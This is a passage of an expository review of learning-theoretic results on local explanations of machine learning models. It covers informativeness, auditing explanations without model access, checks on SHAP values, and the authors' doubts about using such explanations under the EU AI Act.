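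The definition is also strict, because an explanation can be useful to the reader and still count as "not informative". Suppose an anchor rule has a precision of 95%. Anyone who predicts that the next case satisfying the rule will get the same decision as $x_0$ is right 95% of the time, whatever the model is. Yet the rule is not informative for trees of any depth. To calculate Rademacher complexity, we choose the function after seeing the sampled cases, so we can place the 5% of exceptions wherever the labels require them. A real bank has to fix its model before the next applicant arrives. One SHAP explanation also gives the reader the model's average output, which may be worth knowing, but in a rich enough class this does not lower the complexity.

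An explanation can be informative under the definition but useless in practice, because the definition doesn't measure how much information the explanation gives. Gradients are informative for any finite limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope changes. The inequality for gradients predicts the output to within 0.01 up to a distance of 0.14 from $x_0$ if $\beta=1$, but only up to 0.0045 if $\beta=1{,}000$. Günther and colleagues say they don't yet know how simple a class must be for explanations to be useful, and that the next step is to measure the amount of information. They also note that image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate, so a limit on curvature may still allow complicated models.

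*A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) gives a bound on a model's prediction error that depends on how well simple local models approximate it and how little their neighbourhoods overlap. As a function becomes more complex, a linear explanation can match it only in smaller neighbourhoods, which overlap less. For $m$ training cases, the factor that measures this overlap ranges from 1, if all the neighbourhoods coincide, to $\sqrt m$, if none overlap. In experiments with neural networks on standard regression tasks, fairly wide neighbourhoods still gave acceptable approximations, and the factor grew only at about the rate of $m^{0.2}$. For 10,000 cases, that suggests a factor of about 6, compared with a maximum of 100. Trained networks may therefore be much less complex than the most complex function in their class, at least on these tasks. The bound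 becomes too large to be useful when there are many features.

### Checking explanations without access to the model

Everything so far assumes that the explanation is honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect made-up ones. In their example, a company screens job applications with a model and benefits if its explanations look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants, collects many cases with their decisions and explanations but cannot query the model on other inputs.

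In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region around $x$ and a simple classifier that should match the model there. An explanation fails if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how often this happens. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall into its region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

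Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower and an upper bound on the number of cases an auditor needs. For any auditing method and almost any continuous data distribution, there are a model and a set of explanations for which an auditor with fewer cases than the lower bound gets the estimate wrong with probability at least one third. The explanations in this proof are very simple, each predicting a single decision inside a box. With somewhat more cases than the lower bound, a method that checks half of the explanations against the other half of the data succeeds.

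If there are 10,000 applicants and each explanation covers a region containing one person in a million, each region contains on average only 0.01 other applicants, so nearly all the explanations could be made up without anyone in the group noticing.

Regions can easily become this small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, where the model accepts cases on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere and any linear classifier inside it, either the classifier gets at least a sixth of the cases in the ball wrong, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, this fraction is one case in 19,683, and with twenty it is about one in 1.2 billion.

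They conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, and that auditing requires a third party with more access. They add that passing such an audit would not be enough for trust, because explanations that match the model locally can still mislead in other ways.

Their theorems do not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a local classifier. For additive models, a group of users could in fact check SHAP values against one another:

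- People with the same value of a feature must have the same attribution for it.
- The prediction minus the sum of the attributions must be the same for everyone.
- Each feature's attributions must average zero over the population.

If these conditions held for every combination of feature values, the attributions would have to be correct, because the components of an additive function are unique up to constants and the third condition fixes the constants. Real applicants cover only some combinations, so the check is weaker when features are strongly correlated. The check also needs applicants who share feature values, or curves smooth enough to compare applicants with similar values. A model with interactions would fail the first condition even if the bank reported its SHAP values honestly.

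### The authors' conclusion for regulation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, on legal, philosophical and technical grounds, against using post-hoc explanations to meet legal duties to explain. Their argument concerned cases where the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's. Günther and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, stress that their own results also hold when the provider is honest and computes every explanation exactly, for example when developers debug their own models.

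They conclude that current local explanations convey no tangible information unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They find it "hard to imagine" that these explanations could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses of AI, and apply this in particular to the European Union's AI Act.

This conclusion follows closely from the theorems for gradients, because a gradient without further guarantees gives no information about the output at any other input. For SHAP and anchors, the conclusion is a judgement that goes beyond the theorems, since the model's average output and a rule with 95% precision are tangible information by ordinary standards. Günther and colleagues leave open whether explanations with added guarantees can become good enough for safety-critical purposes or whether regulators should abandon them.
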